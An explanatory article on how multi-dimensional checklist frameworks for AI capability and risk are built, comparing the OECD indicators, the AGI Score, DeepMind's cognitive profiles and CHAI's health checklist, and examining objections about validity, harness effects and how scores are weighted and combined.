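# Multi-dimensional checklist frameworks for assessing AI capability and risk, and the objections to their methods

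## What a multi-dimensional framework is and how one is built

A multi-dimensional framework for assessing artificial intelligence (AI) splits a broad question about an AI system, such as how capable or how dangerous it is, into narrower questions, called dimensions, and scores each one separately. Dimensions might include reasoning and memory for capability, or cyberattacks and biological weapons for danger. Each dimension contains items, which are the individual questions, tasks or criteria that receive a mark. The result is a profile (the scores on all dimensions), a composite score (one number that combines them), or a pass or fail. Some frameworks assess the company that makes the system instead of the system itself.

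The older method is to quote a model's single score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. People wanted more than that mainly because AI systems' abilities are uneven. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published nine AI Capability Indicators in 2025. It noted that the language models of the time combined very broad factual knowledge with limited formal reasoning, and it expected different abilities to keep improving at different rates. A single score averages out these differences, so two systems with equal scores may fail at different jobs, and a buyer cannot tell which jobs from the score. The OECD also thought that benchmark results meant little to anyone outside the field, and wanted scales that policymakers could understand.

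### Deciding what to measure

Reasoning and danger can't be measured directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that social scientists have had the same problem with democracy and ideology for over fifty years, and they recommend using the social scientists' method. The designer starts with a background concept, which is everything people may mean by a word, and narrows it to an explicit definition. The designer then builds an instrument that follows the definition, and only then takes measurements.

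Their example is text that demeans social groups. The designer picks the groups, defines what counts as demeaning and lists the phrasings that fit, such as likening a group to an animal. Annotators then count those phrasings in a system's output. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets people dispute each on its own. A member of one of the groups may have a good objection to the definition without knowing anything about annotation. This stage is slow. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, a manual for comparing countries, allows up to two thirds of a project's time for settling the concept and the indicators.

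The designer of an AI framework also has to choose whether to assess a model's capability, its propensity, the risk of harm from its use, or the conduct of the company that developed it. For example, a model may have the capability to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and write code that exploits it. Its propensity is what it tends to do, such as writing that code for any user who asks, refusing, or attacking systems during an unrelated task. The risk of harm from its use also depends on facts outside the model, such as who has access to it, what filters surround it and how fast banks repair their software. The company's conduct includes whether it tested for this ability before release and whether anyone there had the authority to stop the release.

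Evidence about one of these does not settle another. A refusal is evidence of a tendency, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A model may also try to help every criminal who asks but lack the ability to succeed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites the concern that severe biases and safety problems can persist in models even as their overall capabilities improve. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out a Google DeepMind framework for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They exclude propensities from the framework and add that tests of general ability are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do. They also note that a model's measured ability depends on the software and tools around it, so even a capability score applies to a particular set-up.

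Company conduct is even less direct evidence of how dangerous a model is. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so compliance with it is evidence about the organisation's procedures. Even a well-run company's tests can miss a model's dangers, and some models are too weak to hurt anybody however careless the company is.

### Choosing dimensions and items

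The Commission's guide recommends five to seven indicators per dimension and accepts three as a minimum. With only one, any quirk of that indicator fully affects the score for the whole dimension. Deciding where the indicators should come from is harder, and designers have mostly used one of three sources.

Some frameworks take their dimensions from scientific theory. Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, attention, memory and reasoning, and two (problem solving and social cognition) combine the others. They divide each faculty further. Memory, for example, covers facts, events, skills, the intention to do something later, and the ability to forget. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also starts from a theory of human intelligence. A theory gives the designer a reason for every entry and makes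 gaps easy to spot. But these theories are about people, and Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines will have abilities that are not on the list.

Existing standards and regulations are another source of questions. For *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) extracted 382 questions about risk from five frameworks, one each from the United States, the European Union, Canada, the Australian state of New South Wales and Microsoft. Merging overlapping questions left 293. They later drew 10 new questions from the EU's AI Act and 22 from ISO/IEC standards, and revised the bank.

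Designers can also borrow from other industries. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit of clinicians, technology firms, patient advocates and academics, adopted a table from an international forum of medical-device regulators for the clinical risk ratings in its *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024). The table classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how clinicians use the software's output. Software that informs the management of a non-serious condition falls in class I, and software that diagnoses or treats a critical one falls in class IV. Borrowing such items saves designers much of the work of inventing their own, but it also carries over the older industry's assumptions about what can go wrong.

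Experts voted on the checklist's criteria. The document is version 0.3, dated June 26, 2024. Expert workgroups for five areas (usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy with security) wrote candidate considerations, and CHAI surveyed its wider community on how important each one was. The checklist included those that at least 50% of respondents rated "Extremely Important" or that were judged so in a second round of discussions, and CHAI turned these into yes/no questions. Considerations that fell short of this standard but that at least 65% rated either "Extremely Important" or "Very important" went only into a companion table.

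On the survey alone, the rule can admit a consideration that half the respondents call extremely important and the other half call worthless, yet exclude one that 49% call extremely important and everyone else calls very important. The second round could correct such cases, so much depends on who took part in it. *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (Elmore, Mello and colleagues, 2025), whose authors have all worked with CHAI, describes a process that surveyed people from more than 100 organisations and convened over 60 experts, with chairs making the final recommendation where there was no unanimity. It argues that people are more likely to adopt guidelines that reflect their own concerns, but also reports that developers and health systems found the resulting tools too complex to adopt smoothly. Even a unanimous vote would show only what the voters think is important, not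 whether ticking the item makes patients safer.

### Writing the scale

Next the designer writes a rubric, the instructions that set what earns each score. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an invented example with scores from 1 to 10. The question is which parts of aircraft statisticians decided to reinforce in the Second World War. The answer "The areas with the least bullet holes" earns about 3. An answer earns 9 or 10 if it also explains the reason, which is that aircraft hit in those areas often did not come back, so nobody could count their holes.

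Scales differ in the arithmetic they allow. A yes/no item, such as CHAI's "Is there a well-defined target population for the model?", has two values. An ordinal scale puts levels in order but leaves the distances between them unknown. The OECD's indicators are ordinal, with five levels ranging from problems that AI has already solved to performance that simulates every aspect of the human ability. A ratio scale, such as minutes spent on a task, has equal steps and a true zero, so twice the number is twice the amount.

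Averaging ordinal levels treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose model X reaches level 1 on one dimension and level 4 on another, while model Y reaches level 3 on both. X averages 2.5 and Y averages 3, so Y ranks higher. But if the step from level 3 to level 4 is three times as large as the steps below it, level 4 is worth 6, X averages 3.5, and X ranks higher. Nothing in the rubric establishes which spacing is right. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a routine fault of public leaderboards that can reverse an estimated effect and that more data will not fix.

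There is a statistical remedy. Dubois and colleagues treat the visible grade as a reading of a hidden continuous quantity, φ, which a series of cutpoints c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on divides into levels. Their model is

logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ

where P is a probability and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). As φ rises, low grades become less likely. The analyst estimates the cutpoints from the data instead of spacing them evenly, so levels 3 and 4 may turn out to lie close together and levels 4 and 5 far apart.

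Yes/no items are a less reliable way to score safety than they appear. Forty ticks represent twice as much safety as twenty only if every item contributes equally.

### Collecting evidence that means something

The next step is to assign the scores. Burnell and colleagues want private test tasks that no model has seen in training, an outside audit, and a human baseline from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education who complete the same tasks. The OECD used formal tests and competitions where they existed and expert judgement where they did not, which was often the case for social interaction and creativity. Evidence from any of these sources can go wrong in three ways.

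Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct, the quality the test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. In the written part of a driving test, for example, a candidate who has memorised the booklet of questions gets full marks and may still be unable to drive. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that would help. For the driving test, these would include whether the questions cover all of driving or only the part that is easy to put in writing, whether high scorers have fewer accidents, and whether scores correlate with an examiner's marks on the road more closely than with something unrelated, such as spelling. Like the candidate, an AI model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability being tested. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument that works in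 one context needs checking again in the next.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent graders' scores match on the same material. It is often modest. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers used each rubric to rank the same ten AI outputs. The median agreement between clinicians in the later experiments was 0.38 to 0.43 on a measure called tau, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was modest partly because the outputs had improved and many scores were crowded near the maximum. The number of levels on the scale also matters. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI grader chose the correct level on items with ordered levels only 44.4% of the time but came within one level 87.3% of the time.

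But high agreement between graders does not make a scale good. Two teachers who both reward neat handwriting will agree on an essay's grade without judging its argument. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that AI graders agreed closely on an item about violence even though the levels of its scale did not work as properly ordered steps.

Measurement invariance holds when a test measures the same construct in the same way in two populations. Timing people as they climb four flights of stairs is a fair test of fitness among healthy adults, but among people with knee injuries it mostly measures the condition of their knees. Comparing the two groups' times would be a mistake, however accurate the timing. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI systems. A quiz on historical events tests a person's memory, but if the AI system can search the internet, the quiz tests how well it searches.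 They propose, as a minimum, giving the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

### Combining the scores, or declining to

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre for people who rank countries, describes two camps. Aggregators think a single summary score can capture something real and attracts attention from the press and policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. The handbook does not pick a side, but it describes weights as "essentially value judgements" and treats equal weights as a choice like any other. The designer also has to decide how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another, which is called compensability.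 In a plain average, for example, excellent privacy practice can make up for poor safety.

A framework takes less work to build if it doesn't combine its dimensions into a total. Four of the ten steps in the Commission's guide are needed only for composites: putting indicators on a common scale, weighting them, adding them up, and testing how far the result depends on such choices. Some combining is still necessary within each dimension. Burnell and colleagues report a profile with no total, but they still need one score for memory and one for reasoning, each combining many tasks.

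The last step is to choose what decision the scores will inform. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could mark human-level general intelligence. An AI developer may commit in advance to act when a model crosses a stated threshold, and outside groups use similar lists to grade companies. CHAI, however, presents its checklist as evidence for people deciding whether to go ahead with a tool, and rejects its use as a pass-or-fail test.

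### Where the objections arise

Critics have objected to nearly every stage. The dimensions may be the wrong ones, especially when they come from a theory of human minds. The weights may be arbitrary, so that an equally defensible set would reorder the results. AI also changes quickly, and the ratings the OECD finalised in November 2024 were already out of date when it published them the following year. Grading is often subjective, so a system's score may depend on who marks it. A framework does not assess anything missing from its list, and qualities that are hard to measure are easily left out. Finally, people who have to complete a list may come to care more about completing it than about the hazards it is meant to address, a "checkbox mentality" that Lee and colleagues admit their own yes/no questions could encourage.

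## Frameworks modelled on human cognition

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which classified AI systems on a grid. The rows ranked a system's performance against that of skilled adults. A "Competent" system did at least as well as half of them, an "Expert" one reached the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperformed everyone. "Emerging" systems ranked below these and were about as good as an unskilled person. The columns separated narrow systems from general ones. A chess program could therefore be classed as a superhuman narrow system, and the chatbots of the time were classed as emerging general systems.

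The grid had no list of the tasks that a general system must be able to do, so two people could put the same chatbot in different cells and have no way to settle the disagreement. Later frameworks include such a list, drawn from research on people, the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study.

### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of it, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the framework.

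That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists gave many kinds of tests to many people and found that some scores were correlated. For instance, people with large vocabularies tend to know more facts. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such correlations with a few unobserved variables. After using it for more than a century, theorists arrived at three tiers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory beneath it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. By the 2000s, publishers had openly or tacitly used this structure to revise almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person.

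Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains. Each is worth 10% of a total that they call the AGI Score.

| Domain | What a tester might ask for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | The number of t's in "tennessee" | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | The chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4% | 10% |
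| On-the-spot reasoning | The next shape in a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | The nonsense words from a short list, in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | The hobby of a fictional person the model met two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | As many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | A path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
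| Auditory processing | Which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | The colour of an image, as quickly as possible | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Many of these tasks are easy for people, but GPT-5 failed a large share of them. Its scores are very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and zero for remembering a conversation.

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities, and the rules for earning them vary a good deal. Science is worth 2%. A model gets 1% for the top mark in one of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology, which American students take for university credit, and 2% for the top mark in any two. A model that knows no physics can therefore still get the full 2%. Induction is worth 4% and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and supply the missing one. The framework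 uses two private sets of its own, presented both as pictures and in words. In each format, a model gets nothing if it scores below the human median, 2% if it scores at the 90th percentile or above, and 1% if it falls in between.

Visual reasoning, on the other hand, is scored all or nothing. A model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover skills such as mentally folding a cube, reading a chart and telling the time from a clock face, and it gets zero if it falls short on any of them.

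Hendrycks and colleagues define their test through descriptions of tasks, with examples, and expect people to try these on a model by hand with the best datasets available at the time. They usually treat a high score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they want testers to reword questions in case the developer trained the model on them. The definition therefore remains usable when a dataset becomes outdated, but graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people can publish different AGI Scores for the same model, and they leave readers to decide whose judgement seems reasonable, even though the scores are quoted to the nearest percentage point.

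Both scores are for older models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the 57% score is out of date as a measure of AI today. Newer models would probably score above zero on some of the abilities where GPT-5 got nothing. One of these is adaptation, which is worth only 1% of the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, and they consider it related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored as high as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

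In other domains, models can't gain any more points. The hardest mathematics questions are contest problems and university-level probability and calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem mentioned in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It would still get the same 10%, because the definition compares models with an educated adult, not a great mathematician. The cap also limits how far exceptional ability in one domain can make up for a gap in another.

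Hendrycks and colleagues call the total score a convenience that could mislead. In their example, a system scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage, so it would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores with the total, and concede that weighting them equally is only one reasonable choice.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues thought that existing frameworks, including the AGI Score, missed parts of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. They drew their ten faculties from experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. The eight basic faculties are perception, attention, memory, reasoning, learning, generation (producing text, speech or actions), metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses.

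Some of the divisions are reasonable, such as the one between learning and memory. If a model can retrieve stored information but can't take in a correction, the failure is one of learning. Losing the correction a day after taking it in is a failure of memory.

Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of adults the system outperforms on each faculty. If 1,000 adults take the reasoning tasks and the system does better than 700 of them, it is at the 70th percentile for reasoning.

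The result is ten separate percentiles, one for each faculty, with no total score. The lowest matters most, because Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anybody in it. Even then, they would want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no sample contains the full range of human ability. They also want margins of error on every estimate, because a system can give very different results when it repeats a complex task.

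Percentiles from a single sample of people use human performance more carefully than the AGI Score does. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, but the standard they set for that adult varies from item to item. On the science exams, it is a mark that often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam. On Raven's matrices it is the 90th percentile, and on reaction time it is merely average. Somebody who met all these standards would be exceptional, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which most people with a college degree do not have. Using one sample avoids this inconsistency, but percentiles still show only how a system compares with people. A system that is better than 70% of people at noticing its own mistakes may still not be very good at it if most people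 are bad at it.

The bigger problem is that the framework needs tests that did not exist. The paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks in other areas are public, so models may have trained on the answers. DeepMind therefore held a competition with Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants could submit tests of those four faculties or of executive functions from March 17 to April 16, 2026, for prizes totalling $200,000.

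The competition did produce tests. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry, the Optimizer Benchmark, which tests executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is by one member of a pair that submitted tests of metacognition and executive functions and won a prize for the latter. A real profile also needs tests of the other five faculties and, because writing tests is the easier part, a representative sample of adults to take all of them. DeepMind does not seem to have published such a profile.

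### The OECD's nine scales

More than 50 experts worked on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators over five years. Three of the nine scales concern the physical world: vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition combined with critical thinking, and knowledge combined with learning and memory.

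Every scale has five levels, each with a short description of what AI systems at that level can do accurately and consistently. A system that sometimes manages a level 4 task but often fails has therefore not reached level 4. The experts compared the evidence about current systems with these descriptions and chose the level that fitted. In the ratings the OECD published in June 2025, no ability was above level 3.

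These ratings describe the state of AI as a whole rather than any particular model. The level for manipulation reflects what robots can do, and the level for language reflects what chatbots can do. All nine scales could therefore reach level 5, which the OECD suggests could mark human-level general intelligence, because of nine separate systems, even if no single system had general intelligence.

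The OECD calls the indicators a beta version. In a technical report, it responded to comments from computer scientists and policymakers and included a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, that it had left out of the beta. Its team then made updating the indicators one of two priorities for 2026, according to the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*. No revised ratings seem to have followed, and the published ones still date from November 2024, before GPT-5 existed.

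Even so, the scales are already in use. A paper from the OECD (2026) compares them with the demands of different occupations, and finds some occupations most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. A single score for AI could not have separated the two groups. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support is the closest match to current AI. If the comparison still uses the ratings from 2024, it probably understates what AI can do in an office.

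### What each list leaves out

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | A domain, worth 10% | Outside the ten faculties | No scale |
| Metacognition | No domain | A faculty | A scale, shared with critical thinking |
| Social ability | Parts of several domains | A faculty | A scale |
| Robotics | Left out | Motor control, within generation | Two scales |
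| Learning and memory | Three domains | Two faculties | One scale, shared with knowledge |
| Creativity | Some tasks within memory retrieval | No faculty of its own | A scale |
| Hearing | A domain, worth 10% | Part of perception | No scale |

The frameworks treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count thinking time against a model, so one that thinks for an hour and then gives an excellent answer would lose points in several speed tests. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, but they measure it separately from the cognitive profile because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The OECD has no scale for speed.

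The part of the AGI Score closest to metacognition is its test for hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One question asks for the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign. This tests whether a model invents an answer when it has none, but not whether it detects a mistake halfway through a long task and changes its approach, which Burnell and colleagues would want to know.

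Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their framework covers social ability in pieces. It includes empathy under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under vision, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, under reasoning. In one example, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the till, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. A system can answer this correctly and still handle an angry customer badly. Theory of mind is worth 2% of the total, whereas one of the other two frameworks has a whole faculty for social ability and the other has a whole scale.

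The frameworks' treatment of robotics shows most clearly that a framework's purpose shapes its list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body but leave touch and smell for later because it is unclear how much these matter for intelligent behaviour. The OECD devotes two of its nine scales to robots because it wants to advise governments about work, much of which involves moving things.

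All three groups based their lists on human abilities, but they disagree about whether memory should be three entries or part of one. Starting from psychology therefore narrows the choice of list less than one might hope.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

When a psychologist reads out seven digits and a person repeats them, the score measures working memory because the person can no longer hear the digits. A language model that receives the digits as text still has them in its input when it answers, so the task is closer to copying from a page. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for textual working memory on short tasks of this sort, yet they list imprecise working memory among the reasons it could not proofread carefully.

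Low scores can also mislead. A person who can't count the r's in "raspberry" probably has trouble reading, but a language model may fail to count the letters in a word it understands well. Models receive text in chunks, called tokens, that often contain several letters, and Burnell and colleagues note that this process loses information and makes spelling difficult. Speed can mislead too, because the same model runs faster on better chips.

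These are failures of measurement invariance, and identical tasks under identical conditions, which DeepMind proposes, do not prevent them.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning, such as Raven's matrices, predict people's scores on other mental tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues say this need not hold for AI systems, so they treat the matrices only as a measure of abstract reasoning and give on-the-spot reasoning the same weight as every other domain. They also acknowledge that models generate images by direct computation, while people have to imagine them and often draw them. They include image generation as a proxy for the ability to turn an abstract idea into a picture.

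The paper therefore no longer treats matrix scores as evidence of general intelligence, but it still treats them as evidence of abstract reasoning. A model could instead have learned the usual tricks of matrix puzzles from thousands of examples. Keeping the test sets private prevents a model from memorising those particular puzzles, but not from learning tricks that work on similar ones. The ten domains also come from correlations among people's scores, and statistical tests are needed to show whether AI models' scores group in the same way.

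Burnell and colleagues avoid much of this by assessing only what a system can do, not how it does it. For instance, they don't separate short-term from long-term memory, because the distinction reflects how human brains work and may not apply to machines. Instead, they measure how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the model copied the digits, because it produced them.

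That is a good answer for tasks that people want done for their own sake, like transcribing a speech. But repeating seven digits is useful only if success at it indicates success at something else. The method then matters, because copying won't help on a job where the information is no longer in front of the model. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to affect real work (a system that cannot plan, for example, should struggle with long projects), but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate these relationships. Until someone does, a percentile on one of the ten faculties is best read as performance on a set of tasks.

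### Where the system ends

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on a test in which a tester tells the model something, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the original information in a new session with external tools switched off. A model can't pass if it does not change between conversations and has no saved notes to consult. But a developer could easily give the same model a file for notes, and a user who asks for last week's grocery list will not care whether it was stored in the model or in the file.

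A sizeable part of the score depends on whether the model can use external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues also switch off search when they test for hallucinations. To pass that test, a model must make up answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions. Hallucinations and memory storage together are worth 14% of the total, and GPT-5 scored zero on both. With a search engine and a notes file, its total could have been anywhere from 57% to 71% without any change to the model itself.

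Hendrycks and colleagues defend the rule by pointing to what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, programmers paste an entire codebase into a model's context window, the text it can consider at once, because the model will not remember the code tomorrow. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to tasks with weeks of accumulated material. They also argue that searching a database is no substitute for a memory that keeps updating with experience. In their view, observers who mistake these workarounds for real abilities will misjudge how close AGI is.

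The claim that the workarounds are brittle may well be right. If so, a harder memory test would expose the weakness with the tools switched on, and there would be no need to forbid them. If a system with a notes file passed even a test with months of material, it would be strange to insist that it had no memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues also draw the line between the mind and its attachments in a slightly unexpected place. They allow search for questions about current affairs, such as who the American president is, and suggest that a proper long-term memory could be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. So an attachment would count as part of the mind if it changed the weights, but not if it stored text. There is a case for this, since psychologists also take away people's notebooks when they test memory. But they do so to learn about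 the brain, which is not a reason that applies to someone deciding whether to give an AI system a job.

DeepMind's framework assesses the whole system, including any built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and testing the bare model would not show how the product behaves. They add that the human brain also has specialised parts. They admit that, under this approach, a better harness (the software that surrounds a model and passes information in and out) makes the model count as more intelligent, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

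Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect a model's score. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, deliberately used a plain harness to make models' shortcomings visible and comparisons fair. OpenAI objected to this harness in July 2026 because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The researchers estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

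OpenAI sells the settings that it recommends, so it had an interest in this result. But ARC Prize later found an even larger difference in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. The best score with the standard harness, which lets the model choose notes to carry forward, was 62.7% and cost about $26,000. The best score with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests was 99.9% and cost about $19,000. Scores under the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers asked for, while every score under the other harness was above 96%.

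ARC Prize now reports the results from both harnesses, with labels, and did not declare either harness correct. The standard one shows how models compare under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The other shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and other programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results separately, as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the roughly 500 members of the public who provided the human baseline had no such help, not even a scratch pad.

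Reporting both results is better than following either framework's rule. Neither 62.7% nor 99.9% is wrong, and the gap between them shows how much of Astra's success depended on keeping its train of thought. Memory scores with and without a notes file would similarly show how much a system depends on the file, but the AGI Score can include only one of the two.

Where a system ends also affects who gets credit for a result. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of GPT-6 Astra. Neither defined the term. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It reports that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. Within days of these statements,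 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had formalised and checked it. The AGI Society therefore counts the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, not of what Astra can do.

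## Analysis of weights and combined scores

Anyone can test a composite score without running an AI model by taking a published profile, keeping its dimension scores fixed, changing the rule that combines them, and seeing how far the total moves. The GPT-5 profile by Hendrycks and colleagues suits this well because its scores are so uneven. The arithmetic is easier with each score as a share of the points available in its domain. For example, 7% out of 10% for reasoning becomes 70%, and the total of 57% becomes the average of the ten shares.

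### Trading one ability for another

The weights in an average determine how much a gain in one domain offsets a loss in another. If they are equal, a ten-point gain in any domain exactly offsets a ten-point loss in any other. GPT-5's scores of 100% in mathematics and 0% in memory storage add as much to its total as 50% in each would, although a model that scored 50% in both would be a very different product. The OECD's handbook on composite indicators lists this among the drawbacks of composites, which "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" and make the right remedy harder to find if their construction is not transparent.

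*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the objection to the AGI Score. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another (reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory) and that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. He concludes that a system that can't store memories is not general, however good it is at mathematics, and that a measure of general intelligence should not let a high mathematics score hide that gap.

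Hendrycks and colleagues agree with much of this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, but they still average the scores. The objection does not affect their definition of AGI, because a total of 100% requires full marks in every domain and so leaves no weak score for a strong one to offset. Any lower total is open to the objection, and an average does not support reading 57% as "57% of the way to AGI".

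The argument from dependence is weaker than it looks, though. If a lack of lasting memory crippled reasoning, one would expect it to lower the reasoning score, but GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning. Fourati could reply that the reasoning tasks are short, and that a project lasting several weeks would expose the problem. That may well be true, but none of the ten scores comes from such a project.

### A family of averages

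Fourati's remedy is the generalized mean, a formula with a dial, p, that sets how severely it punishes unevenness. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 1, it is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

GPT-5's scores for mathematics (100%) and speed (30%) show how p affects the combined score. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 65%. At p = 0, it would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as p nears 0. This is the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, which is 55%. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which is 46%. As p falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 30%. Lower values of p therefore let a high score compensate less for a low one. If the two scores were equal, every value of p would give the same result.

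There is no obvious value of p to choose, so Fourati uses all of them from −1 to 1. He plots M_p against p and takes the average height of the curve:

AUC score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". He reports these results:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
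| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| AUC score | 7% | 24% |

His average for GPT-5 is 58% rather than 57% because of an inconsistency in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. One summary table lists GPT-5 at 5% for working memory and 58% overall. The detailed breakdown lists 2% for text, 0% for sound, 1% for images and 1% for combining the senses. These add up to 4%, so the total should be 57%. The correction lowers the geometric mean from 16% to 15% and the AUC score from 24% to 23%, which changes nothing important.

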